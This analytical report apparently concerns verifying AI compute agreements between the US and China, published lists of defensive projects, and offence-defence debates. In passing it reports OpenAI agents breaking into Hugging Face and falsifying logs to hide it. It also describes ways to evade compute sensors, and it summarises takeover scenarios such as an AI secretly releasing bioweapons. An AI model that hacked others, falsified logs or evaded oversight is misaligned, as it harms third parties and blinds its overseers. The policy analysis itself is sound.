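Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are computing. Training a large model uses a lot of power for a long time, but so do other kinds of computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone aren't enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

More detailed measurements may work better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electrical current flowing into a chip matches the work its owner declared. The measurements come from one type of Nvidia chip, so the method is still far from ready for treaty inspections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. These records would give inspectors evidence about how known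 chips are used, but they wouldn't cover undeclared chips.

Inspectors could combine these measurements with a check that the declared computation is the one that ran:

1. The owner declares each job and files a cryptographic fingerprint of its code and data. The fingerprint reveals nothing, but the owner can't change the files later without the inspectors noticing.
2. Sensors estimate how much computing the site did in total.
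3. Inspectors choose random pieces of the declared jobs and rerun them on secure computers, to see whether they get roughly the same results.
4. Inspectors add up the declared jobs and compare the sum with the sensors' total.

The last step depends heavily on the sensors' margin of error. If they are accurate to within 5 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. That may be enough for a serious violation, since Baker and colleagues count several thousand chips running for months as large-scale AI. An owner might also invent data that reproduces a result without having done the work, and researchers don't yet have complete defences against this.

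Another option is to limit what a site can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow connections to anything outside it. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the site but wouldn't need to see any code.

An AI auditor could compare logs with declarations and design new tests when something looked odd. Its operators could then wipe its memory, which they can't do with a human inspector. But both sides would have to trust the auditor, and its evidence would have to be sound. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. This is a good reason to record activity on separate devices that the monitored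 system can't alter.

### How long would new hardware take?

Some AI chips already support *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's part. Britain's AISI has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection. Intel reported that 55 flaws were found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024, so states may not want to rely on it to keep secrets from each other.

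Adding new features means designing them, persuading chipmakers to adopt them and waiting for the new chips to spread. Harack and colleagues expect such chips to take several years to make up a meaningful share of AI computing. If every factory switched to a secure design today and the world's stock of AI chips doubled each year, half of all chips would have the new features after one year and seven eighths after three. But the 20 million older chips could still be running, and a violation might need only a few thousand of them. Governments would have to monitor the older chips in another way or replace them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million older chips would cost about $600 billion.

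Separate devices avoid this problem because technicians can attach them to existing chips. Harack and colleagues think some might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. In one version, a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case sits beside the AI chip and can compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test this version in less than two years, not including installation.

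Planners should use the longer estimate. A first device might be ready within months, but precise monitoring could need one for every chip, or millions in total. The most thorough network taps also require redesigning hardware next to the chip. As with respirators and control equipment, AI can speed up design much more than manufacturing and installation.

Little money had gone into this work when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They mention $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware research in 2025.

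### What could an agreement reached now rely on?

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought countries could already verify the pooling of resources for a shared project and, within political limits, the sharing of knowledge about AI risks.

Countries that signed an agreement today could let inspectors count the chips at declared sites, interview staff and look for large undeclared sites. They could also verify a shutdown, because inspectors can check that a building has no power. They couldn't reliably verify that a working data centre was training only permitted models. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than selective limits on training, but it would also stop harmless work, so governments would probably accept one only after a very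 serious incident.

Companies have gone further than governments in offering access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators can start quickly because they need permission more than new technology. Their value depends on what the company lets them see and publish, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic showed. China would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies.

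The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for tools that would help people deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let the US and China pace development without having to trust each other. Amodo has a commercial interest because it supplied the sensors for the study of electrical current, but the three research reports reach a similar view.

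The governments have promised much less. After their presidents met in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither quoted passage mentions verification. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) says the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the two sides would tell each other.

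Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. The channel could still be useful in a crisis, because officials who already know each other could start negotiating sooner, but it would not supply any missing verification tools.

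### Secrets, spies and hidden chips

Governments may refuse inspections because data centres hold military secrets and valuable models. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could check compliance without exposing such secrets. For example, the two sides could build a neutral data centre, run the tests there and release only a "pass" or "fail". This is a good answer in principle, but nobody has shown that such a centre could withstand a determined intelligence agency.

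Monitoring devices could also contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple designs that both sides can examine, keeping the devices off the internet, and taking random samples apart. Devices separate from the AI chips have an advantage here because engineers can build them with older, simpler technology than the chips need.

Evasion is harder to counter, because a country could spread a training run over many small sites or use chips that nobody registered. But it would still need people it could trust. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting staff at Microsoft, and any of them could have reported a violation. As AI takes over more research, a violator will need fewer people, so this protection may weaken just as the technical methods become ready. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a particular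 capability forever. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced systems while others prepare defences.

A system that monitors computing could also help a government watch its citizens or control its rivals. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large operations and require several parties to approve any action that disables chips. They also decline to recommend better lie detectors, which might make interviews more reliable, because governments could abuse them.

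The limit on size will be hard to maintain as algorithms improve, for the reason Toner gives against restricting any fixed capability. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would already monitor groups with the computing power of 16 H100s.

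## Which published lists say what to build first, and how do they rank?

Several organisations have published lists of defences to build, and many of these lists include tools for verifying AI agreements. Most of them present promising projects without ranking them. The others rank projects mainly by how important or neglected the authors think they are. None of the lists seems to match every defence to an AI capability and a date.

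### What the lists contain

Forethought sorted useful AI applications into three clusters in March 2025. The first helps people judge what is happening, through forecasting, fact-checking and work on hard philosophical questions. The second helps them cooperate, for example by finding deals that every side would accept or checking that states keep a treaty. The third addresses specific risks, by automating AI safety research, protecting AI models from theft or watching for new pathogens. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could also help a small group take power.

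Forethought thinks that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and that more than half could reasonably do so later. It argues that few people work on them, that many can contribute in parallel, and that a good tool can direct a great deal of AI labour. These reasons support a large share, but they don't explain why it should be 30 per cent rather than 15 or 50. Forethought also doesn't divide people among the clusters, so a group of ten researchers can work out that three of them should focus on these tools, but not whether those three should build forecasting tools or pathogen monitors.

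IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) contains sixteen proposals, nine for science and seven for security. To be included, a project had to be unlikely to happen by default, possible to finish or fully set up by 2030, and especially important because of advances in AI. The 2030 condition limits how long a project can take but doesn't account for when the result will be needed, so a defence ready in 2029 would meet it even if the threat arrived in 2027.

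IFP later opened a rolling call for more proposals. It asks for a concrete solution to a problem that markets won't solve fast enough, and pays $10,000 to the author of each published plan. One of its suggestions is a non-profit that would combine weak warning signs of bioterrorism, such as suspicious DNA orders and conversations with chatbots, and pass serious cases to the authorities.

Buterin's d/acc map groups defences by what they protect. In the physical world, he separates large-scale resilience, such as robust infrastructure, from protection against disease. In the digital world, he separates cyber defence, where people can usually agree who the attacker is, from information defence, where they often can't. A planner can use the map to notice a neglected field, but it doesn't rank the defences within that field.

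The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research by an international group of experts, also discusses resilience measures, such as stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. The report summarises evidence for governments and doesn't recommend policies, so it doesn't recommend what to build first.

### Three security projects from IFP

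IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) would use AI to fix open-source software and help small teams at places such as hospitals and power plants install the fixes. It would cost $2.4 billion over three years. Non-profits working on open-source security would get $1.4 billion, starting with $100 million for the rest of 2025 and rising to $1 billion in 2027. The other $1 billion would fund installation tools and other AI assistants for defenders. Separately, AI companies would provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap AI for five years.

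The proposal anticipated the delays that later held up Project Glasswing. It would pay for people to check flaws and patches, as well as for the AI that finds the flaws. According to a figure it cites, hospitals take an average of 491 days, about 16 months, to apply critical security updates to their equipment. If open-weight models catch up to a frontier model in four to seven months, a patch released when the frontier model appears would typically reach that equipment 9 to 12 months too late.

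Part of this support now exists, though not necessarily because of IFP. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships. That equals the amount Patchlight called for from all AI companies combined for one year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that OpenAI had faced more scrutiny since its agents broke into Hugging Face. Cheaper AI helps, but Patchlight's funding for checking patches would do more to ease the shortage of people.

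IFP's proposal for detecting pathogens would build the national metagenomic system described earlier, at a cost of up to $100 million a year. Construction would take two to three years. IFP divides $80 million of the annual cost among three sources of samples:

| Samples | Annual cost | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 airports | $44 million | Detect a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travellers have caught it |
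| Wastewater from aircraft at six airports | $10 million | Detect other pathogens before 0.04% of travellers have caught them |
| Patients' samples that tested negative for known diseases | $26 million | Quickly detect diseases that soon make people ill |

These percentages come from simulations, so a working system might do worse. IFP also wants wastewater data within 48 hours of sampling, whereas SecureBio's best time from sample to warning was seven days. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because officials still have to interpret the data before they warn anyone. Private funding has been much smaller. NAO, as SecureBio's detection team was previously called, announced a significant expansion of its sequencing with a $3 million grant, which is 3 per cent of what IFP would spend in a year.

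The third project would protect AI models from theft and sabotage. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a government-led effort of two to three years. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level on the research organisation RAND's scale and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The work would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings, and shared services such as government teams that attack the systems to test them.

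Nevo gives no total cost, but estimates that full-scale secure data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. He would start with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. If a model turned out to be dangerous after training, its developer could move it to one of these sites. The aim is to have the tools ready without making every company use them immediately.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* adds some of the missing dates. The task force wants American AI companies to be able to switch to Security Level 5 (SL5) within three to six months of deciding to. It names automated AI research as a capability to prepare for, and thinks SL5 will probably arrive after that capability unless people speed up the work. METR's finding that Anthropic may already have crossed its own threshold for faster research suggests that this deadline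 could be close. A first version of a technical standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has accompanied the task force's sprint, but it won't protect models until companies build what it requires.

### Lists with a ranking or money behind them

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* puts eight projects roughly in order of how excited its authors are about them:

1. An organisation that tests AI models' character, such as their honesty and when they refuse requests
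2. AI that can reason about large strategic questions
3. An organisation that checks models for sabotage and hidden loyalties
4. A broker for deals with AI systems that may have harmful goals, to encourage them to reveal those goals
5. Tools that improve public reasoning
6. Tools that help people coordinate
7. An institute for the governance of space
8. A coalition of AI researchers who would act together if a company crossed agreed limits

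The list has no separate project for cyber or biological defence. Forethought chose projects that readers might not have thought much about, so the omission doesn't mean it considers these defences unimportant. Others at Forethought disagree somewhat with the order.

The coalition ranks last, although it has one of the clearest deadlines and would probably move up if the list were ordered by deadline. Forethought expects researchers to lose much or most of their influence over their employers once AI can fully automate AI research. A coalition formed after that would have little bargaining power. Space governance ranks just above the coalition, although Forethought is much less confident that space governance matters now.

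Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, ranks biosecurity work in two tiers in its *Request for Proposals* (2026). It planned to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. Its core priorities include protective equipment, air filters, disinfectant vapours and DNA screening. Applicants working on metagenomic detection or ultraviolet lamps, which are outside the core, must meet a higher standard.

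IFP and Coefficient Giving therefore prioritise detection differently, though both worry about engineered pathogens. Coefficient Giving also wants defences that would work if a pathogen were everywhere in the environment, because people would then still need clean air after the warning. Other funders may fill some of the gap. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving has supported, launched its first call for proposals on detecting unknown threats.

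The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of OpenAI, could spend much more. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes the resilience programme he leads there. In biosecurity, he favours defences that work against many pathogens, because AI could help people create a wide range of threats. The programme covers prevention, detection, protective equipment, cleaner air and medical countermeasures, as well as cyber defence.

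The foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over a year across several programmes, and its longer-term pledge of $25 billion also includes work on curing diseases, so neither figure shows how much will go to defences. Both are still far more than it gave away in 2024, which Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts at about $7.6 million.

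A high ranking doesn't guarantee funding. A DNA screening strategy from IFP and the organisation Sentinel makes common standards a top-tier priority and names the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC) as important to that work. Yet SBRC's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium* is an appeal for $162,500 to $539,800 to keep the group running for another year.

The table compares the main lists.

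| List | Date | Criterion | Deadline for each item? | Ranked? | Funding | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin, d/acc map | 2023 | Favours defenders without central control | No | No | None attached | IFP adopted its basic logic |
| Forethought, AI tools | March 2025 | Reduces existential risk and can be sped up | No | No | None attached | Others have built AI forecasters and fact-checkers |
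| IFP, Launch Sequence | August 2025 | Neglected, possible by 2030, more important because of AI | No, only 2030 for all | No | Differs by project | Grants to explore code rewriting; authors continue work on SL5 and metagenomics |
| International AI Safety Report | 2026 | Reviews evidence on resilience | No | No | None attached | It proposes no projects |
| Forethought, concrete projects | 2026 | Authors' excitement | No | Yes, roughly | None attached | Forethought is working on AI character and space |
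| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | April 2026 | Reduces catastrophic biological risk | No | Two tiers | Over $100 million in 2026 | Replies to applicants were due by the end of June |
| Zaremba, OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | Works against many threats | None stated | No | Over $1 billion expected over one year, shared by several programmes | Not yet clear |

Agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people influence several of them. Zaremba, for example, also sits on the panel that advises IFP on new proposals.

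### Why the dates are missing

Leaving out calendar dates is reasonable because forecasts are unreliable and a precise date might encourage funders to wait too long. IFP acknowledges this uncertainty and doesn't claim that its collection is a complete plan.

A list can include a capability and a lead time without predicting a date. For example, an entry could specify that a defence takes two years to build and must be in use before open-weight models can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. Planners could then revise when to start building as new test results came in.

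IFP's metagenomic proposal shows why listing lead times would help. If work had started when it was published in August 2025, the system would be ready between August 2027 and August 2028. Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated some of its models as potentially able to help beginners make known threats, so by that cautious standard the system would be two to three years late. The trial of mid-2025 models found no clear effect on beginners, so by that standard the system might still be in time. Seeing the lead time, funders can tell that they need to find out how much the models help beginners, and decide whether to pay for a faster start in the meantime.

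Most of the omission therefore looks like missing analysis. Some of that analysis needs evidence that nobody has yet, and Coefficient Giving is trying to fund research to produce it. It says it might fund work such as studies of how quickly open-weight models are catching up on specific bioweapon capabilities, and tests with results clear enough to make people act.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a cyber defence plan from the American think tank CSIS, is more specific about timing. It reports that most assessments expect China to match the new frontier models' hacking ability in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. This gives the whole plan a rough deadline, but individual defences would still need their own, because installing a patch takes far less time than replacing a controller in a power station.

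### From a list to a defence in use

Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* divides the work into three steps: choose the areas that matter most, develop technologies there that favour defenders, and plan how defenders will use them. He thinks people most often neglect the last step. For example, a researcher may release a tool meant to speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers need it, whether it beats what they already use, or whether they can get it working quickly.

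Forethought's lists cover the first step well and offer many ideas for the second. Their advice on adoption is more general, and most of the projects have no named customer who has agreed to use the result. IFP goes further by naming agencies, budgets and users, but its metagenomic proposal ends when an AI agent flags a suspicious sequence for urgent human review, and doesn't specify who would then issue a warning.

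For the second step, Moulange recommends asking how long a rival state or a terrorist group would need to turn a new technology into a weapon after learning about it. The question comes from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who uses it to identify risky research, but the answer would also give planners a rough deadline for the matching defence.

Moulange also complained that his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had no special access to the best AI. OpenAI has started to address this by sponsoring access to GPT-Rosalind, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academics, non-profits and smaller companies can apply. Moulange wants randomised trials with expert defenders, like the existing ones with beginners, to test whether such access works. A funder could give the model to half of a group of vaccine researchers and compare how long each half takes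 to produce a usable design.

Staff shortages and paperwork also add to the lead time. Renaissance Philanthropy, which trains leaders for biosecurity projects, cites a count of fewer than 200 people working full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. It expects funders will soon have more money than credible plans to spend it on.

*Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (cwbakerlee, 2026) announced the funder's call on 1 April 2026. The funder aimed to reply by the end of June and then investigate promising projects for one to two months, so an applicant might wait four to five months for a decision. Open-weight models can catch up with the frontier on cyber tasks in about that time, so funders, like governments, need to approve budgets before a trigger is met.

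## Can building defences first work if one successful attack is enough?

A funder could finish every project on these lists on time and still fail if attackers found one catastrophic method that no defence covered. Barnett and Scher therefore argue that defensive acceleration can succeed only if defences work in every domain that matters, which they call "a very strong requirement". They expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to remain much easier to use than to defend against. Fear of retaliation won't make up for missing defences, because it's hard to punish a terrorist who is willing to die.

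Barnett and Scher accept that faster work on defence might still avoid some risks. How much it helps depends on how partial defences combine and whether attackers can bypass them.

### What partial defences add up to

Suppose 20 groups a year try to release a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 5 per cent chance of success. The table shows what happens if people add three defences, each of which stops half of all attempts.

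| Situation | Chance of at least one success in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Three defences that all stop the same attempts | 40% | 99% |
| Three defences that work independently | 12% | 71% |
| Three independent defences, and half as many groups try | 6% | 47% |

The effects of independent defences multiply, so each group's chance of success falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Defences can also reduce the number of capable attackers, as assumed in the last row, by making an attack too difficult for the less skilled groups.

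Assuming full independence is optimistic, because a well-trained team that gets round DNA screening is probably also better at laboratory work. If all three defences stop the same attempts, the second and third add nothing. Even with independent defences, the risk over ten years is high. In this example, they mainly delay the first successful attack, raising the average wait from about a year and a half to eight and a half years.

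*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models how quickly defenders detect an attack compared with how quickly attackers overcome each defence. In this model, a small gain in the defenders' relative speed lets them withstand exponentially more attacks. Defenders can improve their relative speed by detecting attacks faster or by slowing attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

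### When attackers can switch

The protection from separate defences multiplies only if an attacker has to beat them all. Better software patching doesn't stop someone who can make a pathogen instead. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) calls this the "single domain theorem" in its discussion of AI takeover. It argues that if an attacker can win in one domain, and that is enough to take over, defences in other domains don't matter.

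This limits what a good schedule can achieve. Suppose attackers will get dangerous cyber tools in month 12 and dangerous biological tools in month 24, and nobody has a workable biological defence. Using the figures above for both kinds of attack, cyber defences that are ready by month 12 cut the risk over the following year from 64 to 12 per cent. If every attacker can then switch to biology, the risk returns to 64 per cent. Meeting the first deadline gains one safer year, which is most useful if people spend it restricting access to biological models or stockpiling respirators. In practice, many attackers can't switch so easily. A ransomware gang, for example, usually has no laboratory and no reason to start a pandemic.

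Defenders don't always need to be first. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of automated tools that have for years searched for flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders still benefited, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that when the internet was new, worms caused billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders eventually adapted, but their late start made the transition much more harmful.

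### What happens when both sides invest more

AI may help both sides find more flaws, which can favour attackers at first and defenders later. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found this pattern in simple models of ground invasions and of cyber attacks that use undiscovered flaws.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and its owner and an attacker are equally likely to find each one. When the owner finds a flaw, they fix it, so the attacker needs one that the owner has missed.

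| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Once both sides can find almost every flaw, the system's owner has fixed nearly all of them and the attacker has few left to use.

The defender's advantage in the last row disappears if fixes don't reach users. If the owner fixes only nine in ten of the flaws they find, the attacker's chance rises from 9 to 68 per cent. Open-source maintainers are known to have released patches for far fewer, only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

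Different organisations may also be at different points in the table. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that large technology companies' security spending partly protects their customers, but many customers also run their own software, which needs separate investment. AI could therefore help Google find nearly all the flaws in its software while a hospital is still finding half. Some technologies may not follow the pattern. Pilz and colleagues note that Garfinkel and Dafoe's results varied widely between military technologies, and that missiles probably favour the attacker.

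### How long small groups stay behind

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives another reason why faster progress might help defenders. He assumes that large organisations can use a new capability immediately, while small groups must wait until it becomes cheaper. He also assumes that only small groups attack. The number of protective capabilities for each offensive one is then

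(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

Here *s* is the share of new capabilities that are protective, *o* is the share that are offensive, *g* is how fast the total number grows each year, and *T* is how many years small groups lag behind. The defenders' advantage is the ratio of new protective capabilities to new offensive ones, multiplied by the growth during the lag.

If the two shares are equal, growth is 3 per cent a year and the lag is ten years, defenders have 1.34 protective capabilities for each offensive one. Doubling growth to 6 per cent raises this to 1.79. But if AI also cuts the lag to two years, the figure falls to 1.12, below the original 1.34. In a version Clancy considers where AI gives small groups immediate access to some fraction of the newest capabilities, faster science still helps defenders unless those groups get access to all of them.

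The lag may already be short. Open-weight models follow closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and if small groups were only six months behind in other technologies too, the figure at 6 per cent growth would be 1.03. Clancy's model also leaves out attacks by states, and it can't settle Barnett and Scher's objection because it counts capabilities, not whether there is a defence against each threat. A world with twice as many protective capabilities as offensive ones could still have no defence against a particular pathogen.

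### Is the offence-defence balance too vague?

Some critics think the idea of an offence-defence balance is a poor guide to priorities. In a 2026 essay, the blog The Course Correct argues that there is no single balance, because the costs of attack and defence depend on who is fighting whom and what the attacker wants. In one example, a country builds walls to keep out an invading neighbour. A second neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, because it fears the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so a technology that seems purely defensive makes the country less safe.

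Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, answered an earlier version of this complaint by defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, relative to the cost of the defender's forces. This definition works for an invasion, but fraudsters and terrorists usually aren't trying to take territory. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the aim is to push it towards defence either way.

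The criticism is a good reason not to label a whole field or technology "defensive". It is a weaker objection to ranking defences by deadline, because planners can name the attacker, the target and the harm, and then ask how much harder a particular defence would make that attack. They should also ask whether it would make a different attack easier, as the walls did.

### Harm that defensive work can cause

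Attackers can learn from research on defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI to counter a threat may also speed up offensive uses, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict. For example, the Microsoft researchers who tested DNA screening had to produce designs that could get past it, and publishing those designs before the screening was patched would have helped attackers. One advantage of physical protection is that attackers learn very little from better air filters.

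Defensive projects might also speed up AI in general and bring every threat closer. Forethought argues that many useful tools, such as those for negotiation, contribute little to core AI progress. Building them might speed up that progress by attracting investment to AI, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. It is less confident about tools that automate research, because methods that work in one field may help automate others. For those tools, it would weigh the benefit of having them earlier against the value of the lost preparation time.

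This test is sensible, but applying it requires numbers that nobody has. If a tool gets one defence ready six months sooner but brings ten threats forward by a month each, defenders gain six months of preparation and lose ten in total.

Governments may also use defence to justify surveillance. Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance. Barnett and Scher think AI monitors could reduce the harm to privacy if operators wiped the monitors' memories, but whoever controls a monitor can still change what it looks for. Buterin adds that a powerful AI could take over a central monitoring system and use it to attack. He would rather make people less vulnerable than watch everyone. Screening DNA orders is a reasonable compromise because it checks a few risky purchases without monitoring the rest of people's lives.

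### If the attacker is a highly capable AI

Buterin's preference for protection over surveillance also shapes his reply to the *AI 2027* scenario. In its worst ending, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects to the assumption that the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. People in the scenario can cure cancer by 2029, so he thinks they should also be able to fit sensors and air filters in their buildings.

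Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold and stronger immune systems 1.5-fold. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so this would be just enough to stop measles from spreading. The figures are rough and assume that the measures work independently. But Buterin thinks defenders don't need to block an attack completely, because an AI that already has a powerful position may not risk an attack that could partly fail.

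Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security without depending on the leading AI, that AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin is unsure whether the first will hold. He is more hopeful about the second than most security experts, because developers with very good AI could find flaws in their code before releasing it. For the third, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that warns them about manipulation.

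Seth Herd, commenting on otto.barten and Martin's article, thinks defences built in advance could help against roughly human-level AI, but not against one that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expects them to provide months to years of extra safety. otto.barten and Martin say that a defensive AI would have to obey the law, while a hostile one could steal money and break into other people's servers.

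Nobody has evidence from an AI this powerful, so the disagreement depends largely on how far ahead the leading system would be. Buterin's conditions are plausible if other people have AI that is nearly as good, which is one reason he wants capable AI spread among many parties. If one system is far ahead, Herd's view seems more likely. Both views support building defences, but neither gives good reason to rely on them alone. Buterin himself still wants to slow down superintelligent AI.

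### Resilience without extraordinary measures

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think scenarios like this should drive policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning its true probability might be zero. They expect an AI that badly misinterprets instructions to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against this, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company while still in testing.

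Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience doesn't depend on that prediction. They want to strengthen the places where attacks cause harm, whichever AI the attacker used. They favour better filters and browsers that block malicious websites to counter fraudulent email, and screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials to counter biological attacks. They also want schools, hospitals and power grids to get AI-assisted security testing, and consider efforts such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

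They prefer this to what they call extraordinary measures, which restrict companies before anyone has shown harm, burden people who aren't responsible for the attacks, or bypass normal law-making. Most of the resilience measures they propose would help no matter how AI develops. They acknowledge that some, such as releasing more open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

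The main difficulty is that many separate authorities have to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government isn't good at this. Written plans may not help much either. Clancy describes a study by Omberg and Tabarrok, which found that experts' 2019 ratings of countries' readiness for epidemics had almost no relation to how well those countries coped with COVID-19. Countries with more capable governments did vaccinate people sooner, although the study's results weren't very robust. A government that wants to know whether its defences work should therefore run exercises, such as timing how long it takes to deliver stored respirators to hospital staff.
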